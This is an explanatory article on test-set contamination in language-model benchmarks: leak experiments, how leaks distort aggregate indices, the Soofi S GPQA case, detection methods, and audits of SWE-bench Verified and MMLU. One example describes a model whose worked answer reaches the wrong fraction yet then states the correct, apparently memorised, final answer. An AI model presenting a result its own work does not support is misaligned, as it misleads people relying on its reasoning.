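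Leaking test sentences together with their translations raised scores at every dose and point in training. The largest gains were about 9 BLEU points for the small model and 30 for the large one, and on average the large model gained 2.5 times as much. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the clean one, so most of the increase was inflation from learning those particular sentences.

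Leaking only the source sentences or only the translations had little consistent effect on scores, however many copies the model was trained on. Leaking both as separate texts raised scores more than leaking translations alone, but less than leaking matched pairs. Keeping a benchmark's questions and answer key in different files therefore doesn't prevent inflated scores if both leak.

More copies of the full pairs generally caused more inflation, although for some language pairs it peaked and then fell. Timing also mattered. In German-to-English translation, 100 copies leaked early in training initially inflated the large model's score by about 70 BLEU points, but this shrank to about 40 over roughly 100,000 further training steps. Late leaks caused a smaller spike but left more inflation at the end of training. Copies scattered through training left the most inflation and caused no sharp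 spike. This is also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their training data.

Kocyigit and colleagues used only one ordering of the data and one starting point for each model, so some of the differences between conditions may be due to chance. Translation may also be unusually sensitive to leaks, because BLEU scores are higher when a model reproduces the exact wording of a reference translation.

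Other experiments found that the effect of a leak can fade completely. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question could stop making a significant difference once a model had trained on enough other text. Questions seen early in training had the weakest effect. The researchers measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Many developers now train far beyond that amount, so the effect of a leak early in pretraining has a long time to fade.

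*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied small models that wrote out solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of leaked copies and with model size. Fresh training text usually raised scores too, but it also diluted the leak, and beyond a certain number of copies the dilution outweighed the benefit. The researchers fitted curves that predict a model's error on the test text from its pretraining compute. On some contaminated data, models reached a lower error than the curve for clean data predicts even with infinite compute, so if that curve holds that far out, no amount of clean pretraining could match their results on this test.

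A leak during fine-tuning has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on three datasets: 15,000 clean examples; 10,000 clean examples plus six whole benchmarks repeated three times; and 1.2 million clean examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The GPQA Diamond row is calculated from the published averages.

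| Benchmark | 15,000 clean | 10,000 clean plus tests | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Olympiad problems | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42 | 59 | 51 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

The leak raised the average by 10.8 points, but the gain ranged from zero on AMC 2023 to 18 points on AIME 2025. After three passes over the AIME 2025 problems, the model still got 60 percent of them wrong. An evaluator who knew exactly what had leaked, and how often, could not have predicted how much any one score would rise. On GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math, the leak raised scores more than adding over a million clean examples did.

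These results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model has no given answers to imitate. In the clearest real case, the ZebraLogic leak in Olmo 3's training data, there was no run without the leaked questions to compare against.

### Equal exposure, unequal inflation

A larger model can store more detail from fewer repetitions, which would explain why Kocyigit and colleagues found it sensitive to even a single copy. It may also understand more of what it stores. Kocyigit and colleagues also leaked tests in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, which they had excluded from the training data. Even 100 copies had no measurable effect, and the large model's Yoruba-to-English score stayed at about 1.4 BLEU. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before leaked translations can raise its score.

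Beyond that threshold, leaks raised both models' scores more for translation out of English, where they were weaker, than for translation into English. Inflation may therefore be greatest for models of middling ability on a given test, since very weak models can't use the leak and very strong ones have little room to improve.

A larger model can also lose its advantage from a leak more readily when it gets a lot of additional training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, the number of leaked copies at which dilution began to outweigh the benefit of fresh text fell from 32 for a model of 34 million parameters to one for a model of 93 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and Kocyigit and colleagues caution that their own trend may not continue above 8 billion parameters.

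Closed and open-weight models draw on much of the same web, so a leaked page can reach both and still distort the gap between them. If a closed leader is larger and gains more from the page, the gap looks too large. If the leader would have answered nearly all the questions anyway, the follower gains more and the gap looks too small. The experiments support both mechanisms, but none used models near the size of today's leaders.

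### A leak in a weighted average

In a weighted average, the leak's effect on the index is

index inflation = weight × benchmark inflation,

added up over all the leaked benchmarks. Ten points of inflation on a test with a weight of 15 percent, such as FrontierCode 2.0 in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, would add one and a half index points, however other models did.

One leaked test can therefore rarely account for a wide gap. If a test has a weight of 10 percent, a trailing model would have to go from zero to a perfect score on it to gain ten index points. Inflating every test score by ten points would also add ten points to the index. A large error could more plausibly arise this way, for example from heavy practice on all the public benchmarks in an index.

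Some developers divide each score by the best model's score before averaging. The formula then becomes

index inflation = weight × benchmark inflation ÷ best score,

which gives more influence to tests on which even the best model does badly. With a weight of 20 percent, ten points of inflation add 2.2 index points if the best score is 90 percent, but 4 points if it is 50 percent. If the leak affects the best model itself, that model's component stays at 100 percent while everyone else's falls. Suppose the best model truly scores 50 and a rival 40, so that the rival's component is 80 percent. If a leak lifts the best model to 60, the rival drops to 67 percent without having changed.

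### A leak in a fitted ability

Take four benchmarks of equal length and equal difficulty, and a model that truly scores 60 percent on each. A leak raises one score to 80 percent, so the mean rises to 65 percent. The one-parameter IRT model matches the total number of right answers, so with the difficulty set to zero, the fitted ability is the logarithm of the odds at the mean score:

without the leak: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

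with the leak: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

The leak adds 0.21 to the ability estimate, which is measured in logits. On a scale where every 200 points triple the odds, one logit is 200 / ln 3, or about 182 points, so the leak adds about 39 points.

This calculation holds the difficulty of the tests fixed, but an index estimates difficulty and ability from the same scores. Suppose the fit includes only two models, and that without a leak A scores 60 percent on each of the four tests and B scores 40 percent. One test then leaks. The table shows the results of jointly fitting abilities and difficulties for different leaks.

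| Leak | A and B on the leaked test | Gap in mean score | Fitted gap in logits | Fitted gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 40 | 20 | 0.81 | 148 |
| Both gain 20 | 80 and 60 | 20 | 0.85 | 154 |
| A gains 20, B gains 8 | 80 and 48 | 23 | 0.96 | 174 |
| Only A gains 20 | 80 and 40 | 25 | 1.03 | 188 |
| Only B gains 20 | 60 and 60 | 15 | 0.61 | 111 |

When both models gain 20 points, the leaked test simply looks easier: its fitted difficulty falls by 0.88 logits, and the gap between the models hardly moves. The gap grows slightly because going from 60 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, while going from 40 to 60 percent multiplies them by only 2.25. If the leak had multiplied both models' odds by the same factor, the gap would not have changed.

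When only one model gains, the fitted difficulty still falls, by a little over 0.4 logits. But a lower difficulty applies to both models and can't explain why one did so much better, so the fit attributes the difference to ability. The row in which A gains 20 points and B gains 8 uses the 2.5-to-1 ratio from the translation experiment. In that row, the gap is 18 percent too large even though both models have seen the test.

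Sometimes all the models being compared have seen material from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the benchmark's tasks. To the extent that this exposure raised all the models' scores equally, it made the benchmark look easier but left the gaps between them roughly accurate. It is unclear whether the models did benefit equally, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to write one without having seen it.

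### Ceilings and slopes

Leaks also shrink gaps in an average by pushing scores toward 100 percent. Suppose a leader would score 95 percent without a leak and a follower would score 80, and a leak helps both equally by giving each half of the answers it was missing. Their scores rise to 97.5 and 90, and the gap falls from 15 points to 7.5.

Scores can saturate without any leak, just because models improve. Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs this set of graduate-level science questions on new models because scores have saturated. On September 1, 2026, the top three models stood at 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 percent. The test has 198 questions, so first and third place were less than two questions apart.

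A fitted index partly undoes this compression. In the one-parameter model, raising the mean score from 60 to 65 percent adds 39 points on the scale used above, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds 136. The drawback is that if most of the tests in an index are nearly saturated, a small amount of inflation or ordinary noise moves the fitted ability a long way.

The ECI behaves differently, because scores near 0 or 100 percent have little influence on it. In a least-squares fit with the difficulties and slopes held fixed, a benchmark's pull on a model's ability is proportional to the steepness of its curve at that point:

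pull = slope × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score.

An inflated score affects the ECI about a fifth as much when the expected score is 95 percent as when it is 50 percent. Inflation on a saturated test therefore barely changes a model's ECI, provided the model also has scores in the middle range.

The slope matters just as much. Suppose a model has scores only on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), and its ability equals the difficulty that the two tests share. Ten points of inflation on WeirdML would raise its fitted ability by about 0.6 ECI points, while the same inflation on ARC-AGI would raise it by about 1.7. The fit relies more on the steeper test because that test's scores change more with ability. Adding more clean scores to the fit would shrink both effects.

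Leaks can also change the slopes. If strong models gain more from a leak than weak ones, scores on that test spread out, its fitted curve becomes steeper and it gains influence. If weak models gain more, the curve flattens and the test loses influence. A leak that helps some models but not others of the same ability should make a benchmark look noisy, and Epoch AI's newer Bayesian fit gives less weight to noisy benchmarks. This offers some protection against a leak on one test, but the fit can't distinguish a model with similar inflation on all of its tests from a model with higher ability.

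### Soofi S and GPQA Diamond

In July 2026, a German research consortium presented Soofi S, an open model for German and English. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared it with other open models on their own Capability Index. The index is the plain average of five components (code, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an English aggregate and a German aggregate), each divided by the best model's score.

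People who inspected the consortium's published training data found reworded GPQA questions in QA-base, a collection meant to contain paraphrases of the training questions that accompany 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA has no separate training questions. Its entire test is published under the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions. The rewordings were in English and machine-translated German.

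Elie Bakouch, a critic of the release, said that GPQA Diamond made up 20 percent of the developers' index and about 70 percent of their lead over a rival. The 20 percent follows from the definition of the index. The 70 percent can be checked against Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, using the scores in the report. For this calculation, the code score is the average of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python tasks, as it is elsewhere in the report.

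| Component | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best score | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.09 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 3.84 |
| English aggregate | 70.1 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 0.48 |
| German aggregate | 79.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 1.03 |
| Total | | | | 5.86 |

GPQA Diamond accounts for 3.8 points of Soofi S's 5.9-point index lead, or about two thirds, so Bakouch's figure is roughly right. Soofi S led on the test by 9.6 percentage points, or 19 questions. In a plain average with a weight of 20 percent, that would add 1.9 index points, but the index divides by the best score, which was only 50 percent, and this doubles the effect. The true share was probably somewhat higher than two thirds, because the English and German aggregates originally also included GPQA.

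GPQA Diamond would account for two thirds of the lead even if the model had simply become good at science, so that share doesn't show how much of the lead was false. During the last main phase of pretraining, which included QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent. Over the same phase, the model gained 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval, so some real progress on GPQA is likely. If the entire rise was inflation, Soofi S would have scored slightly below Nemotron on GPQA Diamond without it, and its index lead would have been about 1.4 points rather than the 5.9 that stands if none of the rise was inflation. The published scores can't narrow this range much further, because chance alone gives a score near 40 percent on 198 questions a standard error of about 3.5 points.

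The experiments suggest that conditions favored score inflation. The data mix called for ten passes through QA-base, scattered through roughly the last quarter of pretraining, and the developers took their scores from a checkpoint at the end of that phase, before further training could weaken the effect. But the questions were reworded, and when researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on logic puzzles, paraphrases raised its score much less than exact copies did.

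Droste and colleagues tracked benchmark scores throughout training and noticed nothing unusual, because the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually and no faster than scores on some other tests. They now describe the result as slow inflation that cannot be told apart from real progress on a curve of scores over training. Kocyigit and colleagues saw the same smooth rise when they scattered their leaked sentences through training.

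The consortium replied in a revised version of its report, which The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) covered on July 24. It removed GPQA from the evaluation, recalculated every model's overall results, and said their order had not changed. It also withdrew two sets of scores it had labeled "held-out", because they had contained GPQA too. Soofi S had beaten Nemotron by 6.7 points on the English set. Nicolas Flores-Herr, a project member, argued that the episode supports open development, since outsiders could find the error only because the data were public.

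Developers that publish their training data are much more likely to have a leak exposed than those that don't, so a list of known leaks will overrepresent open projects.

The rest of the reply is less convincing. The order could stay the same even if the lead were much smaller, and Bakouch had questioned the lead. The consortium also stressed how little of the data was affected, with QA-base making up about 0.05 percent of the data for that phase. But even a large test takes up very little of the training data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* calculates that a single copy of 10,000 benchmark questions is about 0.003 percent of the training data of a 774-million-parameter model. The number of repetitions and their timing are better guides to the likely effect than the share of the data.

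According to The Decoder, the company Ellamind also evaluated Soofi S on test data it had withheld, and confirmed the results. This is better evidence, because the model can't have seen those questions. But Ellamind is a member of the consortium, and two of the report's core authors work there.

To prevent another leak, the consortium now addresses the cause by checking every dataset against the benchmark's original publication instead of trusting labels. It will also screen its training data for word sequences that overlap with the tests. This would catch the original GPQA questions but could easily miss rewordings like the ones that leaked.

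## Finding contamination in training data and in what a model recalls

Nobody can correct an index for a leak without knowing that it happened. Auditors can search the training data for copies of the test or check whether the finished model can recite it. Searching the data is more direct, but for most models only the developer can do it.

### Searching the training data

The standard check looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words that occur both in a benchmark and in a training document. Take an invented question:

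*A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 5 of them at the market. How many sheep does the farmer have left?*

Its 21 words form 14 overlapping runs of eight words. Suppose a filter drops every document that contains more than 40 percent of these runs. An exact copy contains all 14, so the filter drops it. If a copy has "sold" instead of "sells", the seven runs that include this word no longer match, but the other seven do, and 50 percent is still over the threshold. Now suppose a forum post puts the question differently:

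*At the market, a farmer with 17 sheep sold 5. What is the size of the remaining flock?*

The longest run of words this version shares with the original is "at the market", so the filter finds no match, although anyone who can answer one version can answer the other. Searching for shorter runs would catch more altered copies, but it would also flag more unrelated text.

Anthropic describes its filters in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report released with the model in late 2025. For multiple-choice tests, it removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs, so a page with four could stay. For longer test items, it removed documents with more than 40 percent overlap in runs of 20 tokens. It also removed documents containing a canary, an arbitrary string that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can recognize and exclude them.

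A marker string takes almost no effort to add and causes almost no false alarms. But it protects only the file, since people who quote or translate a question rarely copy the marker, and it works only if the developer filters for it. Several benchmarks also use the same string, so a model that can reproduce it was trained on some marked document, not necessarily the benchmark in question.

After filtering, Anthropic searched the data by hand. It found little contamination for many benchmarks, but the data still contained reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, along with official solutions and answers written by models. One of Claude's answers illustrates the effect. The problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written as a fraction in lowest terms. Claude subtracted one case too many and arrived at 27,903/32,768,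 whose parts add up to 60,671. It then wrote that they add up to 237, the correct answer.

Overlap searches also produce false positives. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that the check on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, flagged more than 90 percent of the examples in some benchmarks. That doesn't necessarily mean the answers leaked. A reading test built on encyclopedia articles will match any training set that contains the encyclopedia, even if the test's questions aren't in it.

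Embedding search can catch the forum post about the flock. Spiesberger and colleagues used it to find reworded questions in Olmo 3's data. However, a strong language model has to judge each candidate, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, describes this kind of method as expensive and dependent on the judge. A developer would have to run it over trillions of tokens.

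Outsiders can search only published data. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches several open collections of web text and lists the share of each benchmark that appears in them. The public can submit new benchmarks. The system relies on exact n-gram matches, so it can miss test questions that have been reworded.

### Likelihood tests

Other tests need only the model, but they require different levels of access to it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes white-box access to a model's parameters, gray-box access to its token probabilities, and black-box access to only its written output.

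| Test | Access | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Gray-box | No word of the question surprises the model |
| Order | Gray-box | The model finds the published order of questions most probable |
| Masked option | Black-box | The model supplies a hidden wrong answer word for word |
| Completion | Black-box | The model continues a question word for word |
| Planted marker | Black-box, with preparation before publication | The model gives arbitrary answers that the benchmark's makers planted |

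Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while most closed services return only text. Auditors can therefore run more tests on open-weight models, which is another reason to expect more known leaks among them than among closed models.

Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known likelihood test. It rests on the observation that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model did not expect. The score is

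Min-K% score = average of log p over the K percent of tokens with the lowest p,

where p is the probability the model gave to a token before reading it. Suppose a question has ten tokens and K is 20, so that only the two least likely tokens count. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.3. If it gave them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4, and an auditor whose threshold lies between the two would conclude that the model had seen the question.

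Membership inference attacks try to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data. Duan and colleagues tested them on large models with public training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and in most settings they barely beat random guessing. A large model typically reads each document only once or a few times among many others, so a single document has little effect on it. Unseen text also shares many phrases with seen text, which makes the two harder to tell apart. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three of the assumptions behind them. They found that methods based on these assumptions could also perform about as well as random guessing on pretraining data.

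A contamination signal too weak for one question may still be useful when added up over a whole benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that add up signals this way, using 25 models. Where they knew what the models had been trained on, only 201 of 335 outcomes (60 percent) were correct.

The most successful method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model definitely has not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia, a family of research models, when the two sets came from the same source. It did worse on real benchmarks, where the obvious approach is to compare a benchmark's training questions with its test questions. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of Olmo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, probably because the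 training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. It also failed to detect that all seven medical models had trained on a medical benchmark's training questions.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write the comparison texts instead. It was right in only 12 of the 32 Pythia cases, because the writing model had just 2,000 documents to learn from and its texts were easy to tell from real ones. With far more data, the method was right in 23 cases. The third method, CoDeC, measures how confidently a model predicts one item from a dataset after being shown another. The added example normally raises the model's confidence, so if it often lowers it, the model may have been trained on the dataset. CoDeC flagged every set of Pythia documents, whether or not the model had been trained on them, so it was right half the time. Zarzecki and colleagues still find it useful for comparing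 many models on one dataset.

These methods also need more questions than many benchmarks have. The setup for LLM Dataset Inference called for at least 1,000 texts in the final comparison alone, while GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number required:

questions needed ≈ (2.49 / (share seen × e))².

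Here e is the difference between the average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of scores on unseen ones. The constant 2.49 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a leak at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If e is 0.5 and the model has seen a tenth of the benchmark, the auditor needs about 2,500 questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, so with the same e, the test is likely to detect a leak only if the model has seen at least 35 percent of them. A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless it also states the smallest leak the test was likely to detect.

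The formula is a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found its predictions wrong in all nine cases that met their conditions where it gave small sample sizes, and simulating the planned test gave safer numbers. They also trained a small model on four copies each of 200 reading questions. Exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases, and paraphrases left a stronger trace than copies with scrambled words.

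### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a test that needs no comparison questions. Most benchmarks are files of questions in no particular order. A model trained on the file in its published order may assign that order a higher probability than other orders. Without such training, the published order should be no more probable than any other.

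The auditor joins the questions in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to all the tokens. The auditor then shuffles the questions many times and repeats the calculation. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Suppose that 2 of 99 shuffles are at least as probable as the published order. Then p is 3/100, or 0.03. If the model had not seen the file, the published order would be just one more random order among 100, with a 3 percent chance of ranking in the top three. An auditor who raises the alarm at p ≤ 0.05 will therefore accuse at most 5 percent of innocent models, whatever their size or design. (An auditor who checks twenty clean benchmarks this way should still expect about one false alarm.)

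A long benchmark won't fit into a model's input, so Oren and colleagues also describe a version of their test that divides the benchmark into sections. For each section, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across sections is above zero. This version needs fewer shuffles, but the guarantee becomes approximate.

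The guarantee covers only false accusations. It fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example if the file groups questions by topic or sorts them by difficulty, because a clean model may also assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The test also misses any leak that doesn't preserve the order. Developers usually shuffle fine-tuning examples, and a question quoted on a web page appears without the questions around it.

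### Masked options, completions and planted markers

Masked-option tests need only a model's written output. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer, but helps much less with the exact wording of a wrong one. The commercial models they tested supplied the missing option surprisingly often.

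The method has no fixed false-alarm rate, because some wrong answers are easy to guess. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, the hidden one may well be 30. An auditor can estimate the rate only by running the same test on new questions of the same kind.

In a completion test, the auditor gives the model the opening of a question and asks for the rest. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu run this test twice, once with the benchmark named in the prompt and once without. If the model's completion is much closer to the original when the prompt names the benchmark, the benchmark file was probably in its training data. An exact continuation of a long and unusual question is strong evidence that the model was trained on that question, but the source may have been a news article that didn't include the answer. Failure to complete a question is only weak evidence that the model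 wasn't exposed to it, since developers often train their models not to recite long texts, and a model can benefit from training on a reworded question without being able to produce the original.

*DyePack* (2025) criticizes the membership, order and completion tests because they rely on a model's internals or fail to detect leaks during fine-tuning. It proposes planting evidence in the benchmark in advance, much as banks hide dye in bundles of cash. The benchmark's makers add questions that contain unusual patterns, and for each pattern they pick an answer at random and mark it as correct. A model trained on the file learns to give that answer whenever the pattern appears.

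Because the makers draw the answers at random, they can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. Suppose there are eight patterns and ten possible answers. A clean model's preferred answer for a pattern will match the planted one with a probability of one in ten, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least 7 of 8) = 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.0000007.

Fewer than one clean model in a million would match seven or more. As with the order test, this bound holds for any model. The method has practical drawbacks. Nobody can add markers to a benchmark that is already public, and a developer who inspects the file may remove questions with absurd answers. The method also misses models trained only on rewordings of the real questions, because their training data doesn't contain the markers.

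### Later training stages and kinds of leak

Reinforcement learning makes leaks harder to find. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested detectors on models contaminated for the study. At first, the detectors could find a leak in the fine-tuning data, but even a short run of reinforcement learning removed much of the signal. The paper attributes this to the way many reinforcement learning methods limit each update to the model, so the effect may be common. When the leak came in a final round of fine-tuning on a model that could already reason well, most detectors did about as well as guessing.

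Leaks in the reinforcement learning data itself are probably even harder to detect. Reinforcement learning does not train a model to reproduce the question, so likelihood and completion tests pick up little evidence of a leak. Researchers found the leak of ZebraLogic puzzles by searching Olmo 3's published training data.

The broadest assessment is Nourbakhsh and colleagues' 2026 review of 55 studies, *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) summarize the review as concluding that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is impossible, infer that contamination can rarely be ruled out and that high scores are therefore weak evidence of ability. The review supports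 the first claim but not the second, because none of these methods measures how much contamination raised a score.

In the thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) found that none of the techniques tested reliably separated contaminated from clean mathematics problems, and that combining them did not significantly help. Contamination brought only modest gains at certain levels of difficulty, and Mathis considers it unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress in mathematical reasoning.

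*Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports better results from combining detectors. Its method sorts questions into clean and suspect, and guarantees that the share of contaminated questions among those it keeps stays below a limit the user sets. The guarantee doesn't improve the underlying detectors, so if they are poor at telling contaminated questions from clean ones, the method can presumably stay below the limit only by discarding most of the benchmark.

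### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

An auditor can show contamination without statistics by getting a model to recite an answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) published several such recitations. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model is given a report of a problem and must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and other developers had made the score a standard part of their announcements.

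OpenAI suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that this parameter was added around version 4.1, a detail that appears in Django's release notes. If the model solved all 31 tasks only because its training data contained such information, contamination added 6.2 percentage points to its score, but some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses.

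For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, official fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply, for instance by writing the first words of the other model's next answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the details in the strongest cases, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

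| Model | Information in the prompt | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task identifier and part of a sentence from the description | The exact fix, including the class, the method and a new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task identifier and the topic of the change | The file and method, the four lines that changed, and a programmer's comment word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task identifier only | Details of the description and the fix, including a new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers |

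These examples are convincing evidence that each model had seen the task it was shown. But OpenAI published no counts, so we don't know how much of the benchmark each model had seen. Without that, we can't tell whether exposure or specialization explains why the Claude models scored better on it than predicted. OpenAI also chose models that do not reason at length before answering, and acknowledged that these models probably differed considerably in ability.

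The audit found a separate problem with the tests. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One task accepted only solutions with a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One such task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

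That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If these tasks can't be passed without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 percent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 percent, after rising only six points in six months.

The two problems reinforce each other. A model that has memorized the official fix can use the function name that the test requires, while an equally capable model that hasn't memorized it fails. OpenAI reported evidence that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed for this reason. Differences between models near the top of the scale may therefore depend heavily on what they have memorized.

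OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, where its probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no complete copy of a fix. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Since only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI did not determine how many of the other passes on broken tasks came from memory or good guesses.

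Developers still use both benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so others can't simply drop the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores.

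Anthropic went further for Claude Mythos Preview, as described in the model's *System Card* (April 2026). A Claude model estimated the probability that each solution was memorized, giving weight to copied code and distinctive comments but not to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If one model's solution to a task looked memorized, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. It varied the threshold for removal and concluded that memorization did not explain the new model's improvement. Removing the same tasks for every model is fair, but the screen will miss a memorized solution that a model has reworded, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the result.

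### The 2026 audit of MMLU

MMLU has been public since 2020, and its questions appear all over the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, March 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on it in three ways. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were closed models, while DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B were open-weight.

The first experiment used a web search in place of the hidden training data. The researchers took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, searched for the beginning of each question and compared the question with the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained more than 30 percent of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer. Of the 513 questions, 13.8 percent were contaminated. Among the broad subject groups, science and mathematics had the highest rate, at 18.1 percent.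 The rate for philosophy, a single subject, was 66.7 percent, but this was based on only nine questions, six of them contaminated.

Finding a question on the web doesn't show that any model trained on it. The audit estimates that contamination raises accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area. It calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. It did not compare scores on flagged and unflagged questions, so the estimate depends on an assumed factor and doesn't measure inflation.

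In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions, once in different words and once with the key people or things described rather than named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and to 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. Memory of the original wording could explain this, but an indirect description also makes a question harder, and GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases it wrote. The size of the drop on the indirect versions is also uncertain. It averages 7.0 points in the results by model but 11.5 in the results by subject, because the two sets of figures start from different accuracies on the original questions.

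The third experiment used Deng and colleagues' masked options and a simpler test that had the model fill in one missing word of the question. A question counted as memorized if the model supplied at least half the words of the hidden option or the exact missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5 percent of questions, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models had memorized the vast majority of the questions.

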